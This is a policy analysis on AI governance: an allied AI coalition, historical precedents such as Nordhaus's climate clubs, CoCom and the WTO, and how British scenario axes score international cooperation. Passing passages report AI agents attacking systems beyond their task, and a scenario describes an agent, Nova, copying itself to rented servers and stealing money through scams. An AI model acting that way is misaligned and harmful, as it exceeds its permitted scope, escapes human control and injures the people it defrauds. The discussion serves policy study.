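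If the democracies adopted the speed limit without China, they could lose much or all of their lead. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, the delay would use up 39% to 56% of a nine-month lead, or 88% to 125% of a four-month lead.

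Lifland, whose group forecasts AI progress, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks the United States should pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that starting in the United States would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to copy or steal. Both arguments favour starting with a small group, but only as a quick route to an agreement with China.

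### The 12-to-24-month lead and Anthropic's stake in it

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic called for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is supposed to attract more partners to the coalition and make talks with China more likely to succeed. The new partners would strengthen the lead, and the United States would gain leverage over Beijing on AI, trade and security. Companies with rivals far behind would also feel less pressure to skip safety work.

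The argument about leverage is weaker than the argument about pressure, because a government with a two-year lead has less need of an agreement and may ask for more than its rival can accept. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections while the Americans kept their bombs until the system was working. It refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949. American superiority did not persuade the Soviet government to agree, though it might have refused any plan.

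Anthropic also has a lot of money at stake. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, reports that the company filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June. Amodei proposed the coalition the same month. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race Amodei wanted to slow and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. In the paper's favourable scenario for 2028, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic would profit from that world even if the talks with China failed.

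This doesn't make the argument wrong, and Amodei also asks for regulation that would cost his company money. But the claim about leverage is poorly supported and convenient for him, so outsiders have reason to want better evidence. Some Chinese engineers already distrust Anthropic. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI and thinks everyone should have it openly and cheaply. Liu is one engineer with a popular blog post, but a coalition that hopes to attract China would have to answer this suspicion.

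### How a club grows

The economist William Nordhaus explained in *Climate Clubs* (2015) how a small group could expand. Every country benefits when others cut their emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Members of Nordhaus's club agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out more expensive than joining, and it doesn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods.

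Every new member of the club raises the cost of staying out for the countries still outside. Suppose a carbon price would cost a country $3 billion a year, after counting its own benefit from a cooler climate. The club's members buy $100 billion of the country's exports a year and charge a 2% tariff. If its exporters absorb the whole tariff, staying out costs $2 billion, so the country stays out. If two of its big trading partners then join, the club buys $200 billion of its exports. Staying out now costs $4 billion, so joining is cheaper.

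Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10% on non-members. Without a tariff, no club that made more than minimal emissions cuts held together. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside. A club can therefore combine broad membership with demanding rules, but stricter rules require a higher tariff. The G7 launched a Climate Club in 2022 but left out the tariff, so governments have yet to try the mechanism.

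### When the reward is also a weapon

Amodei's coalition could add most countries in much the same way. Chile or Indonesia might accept safety tests to get better access to chips, and few existing members would worry about how either country's army used the chips. Each new member would also leave China with fewer suppliers and customers.

China is different because its decision to join is only half of the problem. The members also have to want it inside. Two conditions must hold:

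- China gains more from membership than it loses by following the rules.
- The members gain more from China's compliance than they lose by letting it have the chips.

A coalition can grow only if outsiders want to join and members are willing to admit them. Members of a climate club have little reason to refuse a new member, since it cuts its emissions and threatens nobody. In an AI coalition, the reward for joining is access to chips, which China wants partly because they would strengthen its armed forces. The members are withholding the chips for that same reason, so a larger reward would make China keener to join but the members more reluctant to admit it.

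| | Nordhaus's climate club | Amodei's coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Price of entry | A minimum carbon price | Safety rules and limits on AI-powered repression |
| What outsiders lose | Some export income | Advanced chips, with their commercial and military uses |
| What shutting outsiders out does to members | A small tariff can raise their income | Their companies lose sales |
| What members get if a rival joins | Lower emissions | Safer AI development and a stronger military rival |

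Penalties are also harder to sustain when they cost the coalition's own members money. A small tariff can benefit the countries that impose it, because foreign sellers absorb part of it by lowering their prices. Refusing to sell chipmaking machines, by contrast, costs companies such as ASML a large part of their revenue. Members of an AI coalition therefore have a lasting incentive to weaken the penalty, as the American sales of H200 chips to China have shown.

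Nordhaus's outsiders also have only one club to join, whereas a country that finds Amodei's conditions too strict can use Chinese models, many of them cheap and open, and join China's own organisation. If those models stay a few months behind the best American ones, many governments will consider them good enough.

Admitting China would be less dangerous if the members could verify through inspections that chips there were running only permitted work. They could also begin with benefits that are easier to withdraw, such as access to models that run in members' own data centres, because a company can close an account in minutes but can't easily recover a chip it has shipped. But Chinese developers could use the accounts for distillation, which Anthropic wants governments to stop.

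### The trade system that China joined

The trade system is the most encouraging precedent for a club that grows. Twenty-three governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), now has more than 160 members. China applied to rejoin the system in 1986 and became a member in December 2001. It wanted secure access to foreign markets so much that it accepted harder terms than most earlier members had accepted. For example, other countries could use a special procedure against sudden surges of Chinese goods for 12 years.

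The club grew to include China, a communist state, because trade benefited both sides overall and because nobody required China to become a democracy first. President Bill Clinton argued in 2000 that membership would encourage political freedom there. It did not, and in 2018 the US trade representative told Congress that the United States had made a mistake in supporting China's entry on terms that failed to open its economy. Some economists think the gains were worth it, but this history makes a promise to admit China to another club less believable in Washington.

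The trade system also grew slowly. China's accession to the WTO took 15 years, and a country that began joining an AI coalition now and took as long would become a member in 2041. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. A coalition could admit members much faster than the WTO and still finish expanding long after the period its founders worry about most.

### CoCom and what replaced it

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is a closer precedent for a club that denies technology to outsiders. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and soon extended the controls to China. CoCom had no treaty, and its members kept their deliberations secret. Any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item, which is a much deeper commitment than any the San Francisco signatories have made.

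CoCom's controls did not stop every restricted sale. In the early 1980s a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, secretly sold the Soviet Union machines for shaping ship propellers, and American officials said these helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Still, CoCom lasted for more than four decades. In that time the Soviet Union never changed its political system to gain admission, and the members never invited it to. The members eased the controls on China in the 1980s largely because China was a useful counterweight to Moscow.

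CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia but not China. The wider membership came with weaker rules. Wassenaar's members agree on lists of sensitive goods and exchange information about sales, but each decides for itself what to export. Changing the lists requires consensus. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several allied governments have introduced controls on chips and quantum technology outside the arrangement because Russia could block them within it.

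The export control club admitted its former rival only after the rivalry had ended, and the other members had to work around that country when the rivalry returned. Amodei's coalition would need to admit China while the two sides were still competing.

A different export club included rivals much earlier. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union was one of its seven original members, during the Cold War, and China joined in 2004. Washington and Moscow could cooperate because they were restricting third countries, and both already had the bomb. The closest equivalent in AI would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists and everyone else. Smaller states would have good reason to resent it, but it would not require either power to disarm.

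### Ryan on verification and legitimacy

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, accepts Amodei's account of the risks but wants the rules to be global from the start because these risks cross borders. Amodei hopes that universal membership will come later.

On verification, Ryan objects that inspectors need access wherever the risks are, but a coalition can inspect only where political trust already exists. On legitimacy, he objects that governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with an epidemic. Ryan adds that democracies claim authority because people have a say in their decisions, and that they weaken this claim when they write rules for others without involving them.

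He proposes that the UN General Assembly begin work on verification before the next large advance in AI, and that the most exposed countries play a central role in setting standards. A body with authority beyond any single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. His model is the nuclear age, which produced alliances but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors, both of which covered rivals as well as allies.

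Ryan acknowledges that governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, only for the United States to reject the draft in 2001. He takes this as a reason to start early. AI may be somewhat easier to inspect than biology, since a large training run needs a data centre, while a dangerous germ can be made in a small laboratory. But Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, call the science of verifying AI "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

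The best reply to Ryan is that a coalition can start inspecting its own members while the UN is still negotiating. Even a small coalition that included the United States would cover most frontier developers, and it wouldn't need Nigeria's consent to test models built in California. Nuclear inspections partly grew this way. In the 1950s the United States reserved the right to inspect the reactors and fuel it supplied to friendly countries, and in the 1960s it began handing those inspections over to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ryan's plan would also need American support, and the United States voted against even appointing the UN's scientific panel.

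This reply works for rules that members apply to themselves. It is much weaker when the coalition tries to control what outsiders build, because the coalition has no inspectors in China and China had no part in writing the rules. The nuclear precedent supports Ryan on this point, since the Soviet Union belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency from its founding in 1957. An allied inspection system could avoid some of these problems by publishing its methods and letting outside experts help design them, so that other countries could later adopt the system without accepting the coalition's politics.

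### Tegmark on a race nobody can win

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the idea of an allied lead. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) responds to an earlier essay by Amodei, which proposed that democracies use AI to gain military superiority and then offer AI's benefits to countries that supported them. Tegmark calls this a delusion because it assumes that whoever builds superhuman AI first will control it. Nobody knows how to do that, and AI's abilities are growing faster than the methods for controlling it. If that continues, a coalition that builds superhuman AI first will lose control of it.

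The attempt would also give Chinese leaders a reason to speed up or sabotage allied projects. Tegmark thinks that both governments have a selfish reason to stop, because neither wants to lose power to a machine. Each could set safety standards at home that no uncontrollable system would pass, and continue to develop AI tools for medicine, science and industry. Both would then want to hold everyone else to the same standards.

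Amodei has since provided some support for Tegmark's first point. He wants a slowdown partly because, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Amodei now wants to use part of the lead to work on safety, which answers the charge that the allies would race as fast as they could. Unlike Tegmark, he still believes that careful developers can make the remaining risk very small.

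It is harder for Tegmark to say what a government should do if its rival will not stop. Suppose two countries each run a project with an independent 20% chance of staying under control. The probability that at least one project escapes is 96%. It falls to zero if both countries stop, but only to 80% if one stops alone, and the other country then gets whatever benefits there are. On these numbers, Tegmark is right that racing is self-defeating for the two countries together. But because stopping alone leaves most of the danger in place, a government that expects no cooperation has a reason to keep its lead and slow its rival down.

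Tegmark's proposal therefore depends on whether Chinese leaders come to believe in the danger. In September their foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. Leicht and Singer think the refusal probably reflects the rivalry more than a settled view of the risks, and may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If they are right, sharing such evidence could do more to bring China into an agreement than withholding another generation of chips.

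## Whether scenario axes should record who coordinates

A government planning for 2030 doesn't know whether allies, the two leading powers, all countries or none will set limits on frontier AI. Scenario writers have to decide how much of that uncertainty to build into their axes. The British government uses a single scale from less cooperation to more, and its latest scenarios show what such a scale includes and leaves out.

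### Six uncertainties and a five-point scale

*AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, is built on six uncertainties:

- capability: how fast AI improves, and where it matches or beats people
- distribution and model access: how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can use their models
- security: whether AI stays under control, and how much harm malicious users do with it
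- adoption: how widely people use AI, and how much autonomy they give it
- labour displacement: whether AI replaces workers or helps them
- global cooperation: how far nations cooperate, and whether competition over AI makes conflict worse

Each axis runs from 1 to 5, with the ends set at the limits of what the office considers plausible by 2030. A 1 for capability therefore still means AI much better than the systems of 2026. As the office describes it, a 5 for cooperation leaves room for a good deal of rivalry.

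| Part of the axis | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | "Rivalry to develop the most powerful and militarised AI systems" | "Strategic competition and the militarisation of AI persists" |
| Relations between states | "international fragmentation and conflict" | "nations agree on shared AI governance standards" |
| Supply chains | "AI supply chains are disrupted" | "AI supply chains are relatively stable" |

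The office's annex lists three components of the axis: international cooperation, global conflict and globalised supply chains. These can move in different directions. If the allies agreed on strict safety standards during a war over Taiwan, the world would be near the top of the scale on standards and at the bottom on supply chains, and anyone giving it a single score would have to average the two somehow.

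The same problem was visible in the first edition, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which the same office drafted in 2023 for the Bletchley summit. The high end of its cooperation axis had "international partners" sharing resources and aligning their regulations. "Partners" could mean allies or everyone. In its evidence chapter, the office asked whether AI governance in 2030 would be coordinated or split between geopolitical blocs. It also observed that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had strengthened ties among Western countries and their allies in the Indo-Pacific. So the war had raised the level of conflict, which lowers the score, and brought the allies closer together, which raises it. (The caption to a picture of flags in that edition also lists China as a member of the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western-led group that it had not joined.)

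### Which states cooperate in the five scenarios

These are the scores for the 2026 scenarios, taken from the headings of each narrative.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
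| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Augmented Growth is the only scenario whose narrative names states that have agreed on common rules. "Allies, including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have set shared safety standards for the most capable systems. (The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.) Wider international baselines also exist, but countries only partly comply with them, and people increasingly suspect that "certain nations" are evading them. The office doesn't say whether China has accepted the baselines, so the top score could describe a world in which it has or one in which it hasn't.

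The Slow Burn scenario gets a 3 even though it involves no agreement. Governments are using more trade controls, and state hackers attack often. The score seems to reflect good cyber defences, which keep the attacks from escalating but aren't a form of cooperation.

The remaining three scenarios are harder to compare. In Open Frontier, the world has mostly split into American and Chinese spheres of influence, and Western regulations have little effect on the leading Chinese models. In Transformation Economy, Britain and many other countries depend on American technology, and their access to the best systems sometimes depends on their foreign policy. That narrative doesn't mention war or broken supply chains, yet it gets a 1, the same as Take-Off, where the arms race is as tense as the Cold War.

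Allies also coordinate in Take-Off, where "AI alliance" blocs have proliferated and the American project gives the Five Eyes limited access to its best models after a delay of several months. Groups of allies therefore appear both in the scenario with the highest cooperation score and in one of the two with the lowest, which readers could not infer from the scores alone.

A charitable explanation for the 5 is that the scale ends at what is plausible by 2030, and the office may have thought standards among allies were the most anyone could hope for by then. Its advice on testing plans against shocks supports this reading, since it gives universal support for safety standards as an example of an event "we don't expect to happen". That was reasonable in June 2026, but it leaves planners with no scenario in which the United States and China clearly agree on anything. Three months later, the two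 governments announced their dialogue and incident channel.

### Why labour displacement got its own axis

The Government Office for Science has already split one axis. In the first edition, effects on jobs belonged to the uncertainty about how widely people use AI. After reviewers commented, the office made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, which "avoids conflating how widely AI is used with how it affects jobs".

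Scoring adoption and displacement separately was useful. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 for adoption, but displacement is 2 in Augmented Growth and 5 in Take-Off. With the same amount of AI use, employment is stable in the first scenario and unemployment is above recession levels in the second. A minister planning retraining schemes would want to know which scenario to prepare for.

The same reason mostly applies to cooperation. How much states coordinate and which states do so can vary separately, and a policy can succeed with one group of states and fail with another. The parallel isn't exact, because job losses are a consequence of using AI, while membership is a feature of the cooperation itself. The question "how much do states cooperate?" is arguably incomplete without "which states?", whereas "how widely do people use AI?" makes sense alone. If anything, this difference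 strengthens the argument for recording membership.

The office's glossary also requires axes to be independent of each other, and adoption and displacement don't fully meet this requirement. Across the five scenarios, the correlation between their scores is about 0.73, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together in proportion. Because the office chose the scores itself, the correlation shows that it accepted a fair amount of overlap to keep a useful distinction, but it isn't evidence about the real economy.

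### Three worlds with the same average

Suppose a planner replaced the cooperation axis with two scores, one for coordination inside the US-led group and one for coordination between the United States and China. Both could use the same scale of depth:

1. No agreement
2. Shared statements, or contacts without obligations
3. Regular practical work, all of it voluntary
4. Binding rules, with each government checking itself
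5. Binding rules that other members can verify

Three hypothetical worlds have the same average score of 3. With the allied score first, a *tight bloc* scores (5,1), a *halfway world* (3,3) and a *two-power pact* (1,5). The tight bloc is also assumed to share chips among its members and deny them to China, since safety rules alone would not imply that.

| | Tight bloc (5,1) | Halfway world (3,3) | Two-power pact (1,5) |
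|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | Low among allied companies, high between the bloc and China | Moderate on all sides | Low between American and Chinese companies while the pact holds |
| Chip access | Easy for allies, very limited for China | Some controls, some negotiated sales | Both powers have chips under inspection, and others depend on them |
| Incident warning | Fast among allies, none between the bloc and China | Voluntary reports in both directions | Fast between Washington and Beijing, late for everyone else |
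| Joint slowdown | Feasible among allies for about as long as their lead lasts | Hard to verify, so probably brief or symbolic | Feasible for the two countries with 82% of AI compute |
| Third countries | Under pressure to join the bloc or buy from China | Free to work with both | Subject to rules they had no part in writing |

In the tight bloc, allied companies can't gain by skipping safety work. Removing that incentive was the main benefit of a merger in the race model. The companies still have to watch China, since any slowdown would use up part of their four-to-nine-month lead. If an allied AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, nobody would call Beijing to explain what had happened.

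The halfway scenario is less safe than its scores suggest, because everything in it is voluntary. A company that loses customers to a careless competitor can stop taking part. Its advantage is that officials on both sides know one another and have exchanged real reports, so they could build on that cooperation after a serious accident. Countries such as Kazakhstan or Viet Nam, which belong to both American-led and Chinese-led groups, would also find it the most comfortable of the three scenarios.

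A pact between the two rival powers does most to slow frontier AI development, but it may be hard to sustain with an allied score of 1. Monitoring chips would still require help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, and inspectors would struggle to find a hidden data centre if Washington had stopped coordinating with all three. Either the allied score would have to rise or the rivals' score of 5 would become doubtful, so the two scores are not completely independent at the top of the scale.

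Combining the scores differently would not solve the problem. Taking the lower of the two would give the halfway world a 3 but both the tight bloc and the pact a 1. Counting coordination between rivals twice would separate all three, with totals of 7, 9 and 11, but (5,2) would then look the same as (3,3). Any single number hides some differences, so using one makes sense only if planners don't need those differences.

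### Scoring December 2026

The US-led group scores about 3 on this scale. Its safety institutes have run three joint tests and published shared guidance, all voluntarily. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines have legal force, which might justify a 4 for chips alone, but each government decides its own rules. Anyone who gives more weight to the apparent end of joint testing after July 2025 could argue for a 2.

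Coordination between the United States and China gets a 2. The two countries have a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a planned memorandum on military crisis communications and an incident channel that probably wasn't working by mid-November. The Associated Press reported that some experts think the working groups set up after the September summit could keep problems from escalating, though the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months at that summit. If the incident channel begins to carry regular reports, the score should rise to 3.

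That puts December 2026 at (3,2), with an average of 2.5. The average would be the same at (2,3), where the United States was quarrelling with its allies but working steadily with China. The two scores could swap within a few months if Congress passed the MATCH Act, the Dutch retaliated by ending their cooperation on export controls, and the incident channel started working.

The MATCH Act shows another difficulty with scoring. If the Dutch and Japanese governments met its 150-day deadline only because they feared American penalties, the allies' rules would be stricter and more alike, so the allied score would probably rise. But the governments would trust Washington less and might abandon the rules at the first opportunity. A depth score would not reflect this reluctance because it records only what states have to do.

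The present could score a 2 or a 3 on the British scale. Its trade controls resemble those in Slow Burn, which scores 3, and its partial split into American and Chinese groups resembles Open Frontier, which scores 2.

### The "Diplomacy" scenario and its two endings

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a rival set of five scenarios written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives more detail about who takes part. Most of the scenarios have two endings. In "Diplomacy", several forms of coordination follow one another.

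The scenario begins with coordination among allies. In September 2026, Britain and Canada host a security summit without formally inviting China, although many leading Chinese researchers attend and help start a working group on verifying treaties. At a later G7 summit, Britain argues for a research programme run by an alliance of democracies. The proposal fails because relations between the United States and the EU are bad and the US government sees little to gain from sharing intelligence with a region whose AI industry lags behind.

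An accident follows in late 2027, when an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, mostly through online scams. The sum is small but the public is frightened, and governments pool money for safety research. The American and Chinese presidents get a hotline. In 2029 they use it to agree that neither country will let its companies release more capable models to the public, though both may keep developing them internally. They also ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

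From that agreement the story divides:

- In "Licensed Utopia", the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty in 2031. Companies need licences to build models above a capability threshold and must accept inspections. They also pay a 25% tax, which the treaty countries share out partly according to population and need.
- In "Unstable Pause", the deal remains between the two powers. Safety institutes outside the United States can't study the newest models, because nobody may release them, so they test their ideas on older ones. In 2031 a new American president allows a limited twelve-month trial of a stronger system, and China does the same within days.

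"Unstable Pause" gives one reason a two-power pact could make AI less safe. The pact shuts out some of the people trying to find ways to control AI. Britain's AI Security Institute would have good reason to plan for such a world, but it could not tell that from a high score for global cooperation.

The two endings differ in more than membership, however, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. In "Licensed Utopia", researchers also invent a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, while in "Unstable Pause" they lose the ability to read the models' reasoning. Much of the difference between a happy ending and an unhappy one comes from this technical luck. The comparison would have been more informative if both endings had the same science and differed only in their signatories.

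The method behind the scenarios is cruder than the stories because it reduces each factor to a yes-or-no question. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine that it judged reasonably independent in cause and effect. Two concern relations between states. One is whether the United States and China have both launched huge state-backed projects to beat each other. The other is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most dangerous models.

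Separating rivalry from agreement improves on the British axis. But an alliance of democracies with strict rules gets a "no" for agreement because China is missing. The deal between the two presidents also gets a "no", because it has two members instead of 20. A tight bloc, a two-power pact and no coordination would look alike on these factors alone, unless the level of rivalry differed. Özcan and colleagues could tell them apart only because they recorded who signed what.

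### Three ways to record who coordinates

A planner could keep one axis, use two scores or choose from a list of types. The list would have five entries: no coordination, one bloc, rival blocs, two-power coordination and universal coordination. All but the first could be shallow or deep, making nine possibilities.

With two values for each score and for each of the other five British axes, the designs compare as follows.

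| Design | Combinations | What it can separate | What it still confuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | 64 | More cooperation from less | A tight bloc with a two-power pact |
| Two scores | 128 | A tight bloc from a two-power pact | One bloc with rival blocs |
| Five types with depth | 288 | All five forms of coordination | Worlds in which several forms exist at once |

Two scores are easy to understand and would show at a glance how far (5,1) is from (1,5), but they leave out everyone else. A tight American bloc scores (5,1) whether China is isolated or leads an equally tight bloc, although the second case is much harder on countries caught between the two blocs. A universal treaty and a two-power pact alongside a strong American alliance both score (5,5), even though Brazil, for example, would have a vote under the treaty and no say under the pact.

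The list of types avoids these mistakes but requires a planner to choose one type even when several exist at once. In December 2026 there were allied groups, a Chinese-led organisation, a two-power dialogue and a UN forum, all fairly shallow. A planner could label the world by whichever arrangement limits frontier developers most strictly, but at present they would be choosing among arrangements that set no firm limits.

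In another scenario by Özcan and colleagues, the United States, the EU and China hurriedly pass similar laws against publishing the weights of large models, while the next AI summit attracts mostly Western countries. The three are coordinating in practice, but hardly through any institution described in the list.

Some planners leave cooperation off the axes. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a workshop in Ottawa with about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. Its axes are how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many frontier developers there are and how far apart they are. Cooperation is considered afterwards, as a possible response to a scenario. For instance, governments cooperate to avoid war in a scenario with several controllable superintelligences, and to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable system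 in another.

This is appealing because a government can choose whether to cooperate but not how quickly AI improves. It also suggests which governments need to take part. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think avoiding the worst risks will probably require cooperation among all the governments with authority over the most advanced AI companies. If a third country's company reached the frontier, that country would have to join too.

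Neither Canada nor Britain can decide whether the United States and China cooperate, so for them relations between the two powers are an outside uncertainty, much like the speed of AI progress. The Government Office for Science leaves new British government policies out of its scenarios but lets other governments act, which is sensible for its own readers. An American edition of the same scenarios would have more reason to treat a deal with China as a policy option.

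### What a second score would cost

A seventh axis would give planners 40% more pairs of outcomes to check. For the 2023 scenarios, the office tested each outcome on one axis against each outcome on the others and threw out what didn't fit. Six axes produce 60 such pairs, and seven produce 84. The number of full combinations would double from 64 to 128, but planners don't study every one. The second edition also went from five axes to six and still ended with five scenarios. The extra burden would fall mainly on readers, who would have one more number to remember for each scenario.

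A more serious objection is that the two scores may move together. If close allies are always the first step towards an agreement with China, or if a serious accident makes every government more willing to cooperate, one score would capture most of the information. The scores may also move in opposite directions, as when a chip embargo unites the allies and angers Beijing. Both kinds of coordination advanced slightly in the autumn of 2026, when the San Francisco Declaration and the Shenzhen summit came four days apart. That evidence is ambiguous, and nobody has enough cases to estimate the relationship.

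Many policies work equally well whoever coordinates. Fixing security flaws in hospital software and training civil servants to recognise an AI system's mistakes would help in all three scenarios. A health ministry considering such policies might reasonably decide that it doesn't need to know whether China has signed an agreement.

Britain's health department has adapted the cooperation axis to record whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much influence the country has over international standards. This is a fair argument for keeping the shared axis simple and letting each department fill in the details. The argument is weaker for departments that share a plan, because the foreign ministry might assume that "high cooperation" includes China while the defence ministry assumes that it doesn't.

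### A test for splitting the axis

Whether to split the axis depends on the decision being made. A planner can compare two worlds with the same overall score but different participants. One axis is enough if at least one of those worlds could not realistically happen in the period the plan covers, or if knowing which was coming would not change her choice.

Suppose a British official has to make sure that AI models used in public services are safe. She can rely on test results from allied institutes or pay for a national centre that tests every model itself. The invented scores below show how well each plan would work, out of 10. Hospital repairs, which she would pay for from a separate budget, are included for comparison.

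| Plan | Tight bloc | Halfway world | Two-power pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on allied test results | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Build a national test centre | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Repair hospital software | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With one axis, all three worlds have a cooperation score of 3. She would probably picture something like the halfway world and rely on the allies, since 6 is better than 5. That plan would fail badly under a two-power pact, where the allied institutes would have stopped sharing results. The hospital repairs are the same in all three worlds, so adding the extra score would be wasted effort for them.

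How likely the pact is also matters, since a barely possible world shouldn't get its own axis just for being interesting. If she gave the tight bloc and the halfway world a 40% chance each and the pact 20%, relying on allies would score 6.0 on average, and she should stick with it. If she gave the pact 60% and the other two 20% each, the average would fall to 4.0, and the national centre would be the better choice.

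Stress-testing lowers this threshold, because its purpose is to find plans that hold up in every scenario. The Government Office for Science deliberately gives no probabilities. An official who wants to avoid disaster would compare the worst result for each plan, which is 2 for relying on allies and 5 for the national centre. She might then choose the centre even if she thought the pact unlikely, but only if the scenarios she was given included the pact.

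By this test, officials working on defence, foreign policy and AI security need to know who coordinates, but most of those working on domestic policy don't. Since every British department uses the scenarios, the case for adding a seventh axis is weak. There is a good case for instead adding a sentence to each narrative that names the main participants and makes clear whether the United States and China are bound by the same rules.

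Augmented Growth needs more than a sentence, because its score of 5 depends on standards whose membership is unclear. The office could borrow the idea of two endings from "Diplomacy" and keep the technology the same in both. In one, China has accepted the safety standards and lets foreign inspectors check compliance. In the other, only the allies have accepted them, and Chinese models reach British users without the same tests. Departments would have one more story to read, but those that depend on the standards could see whether their plans would still work without China.
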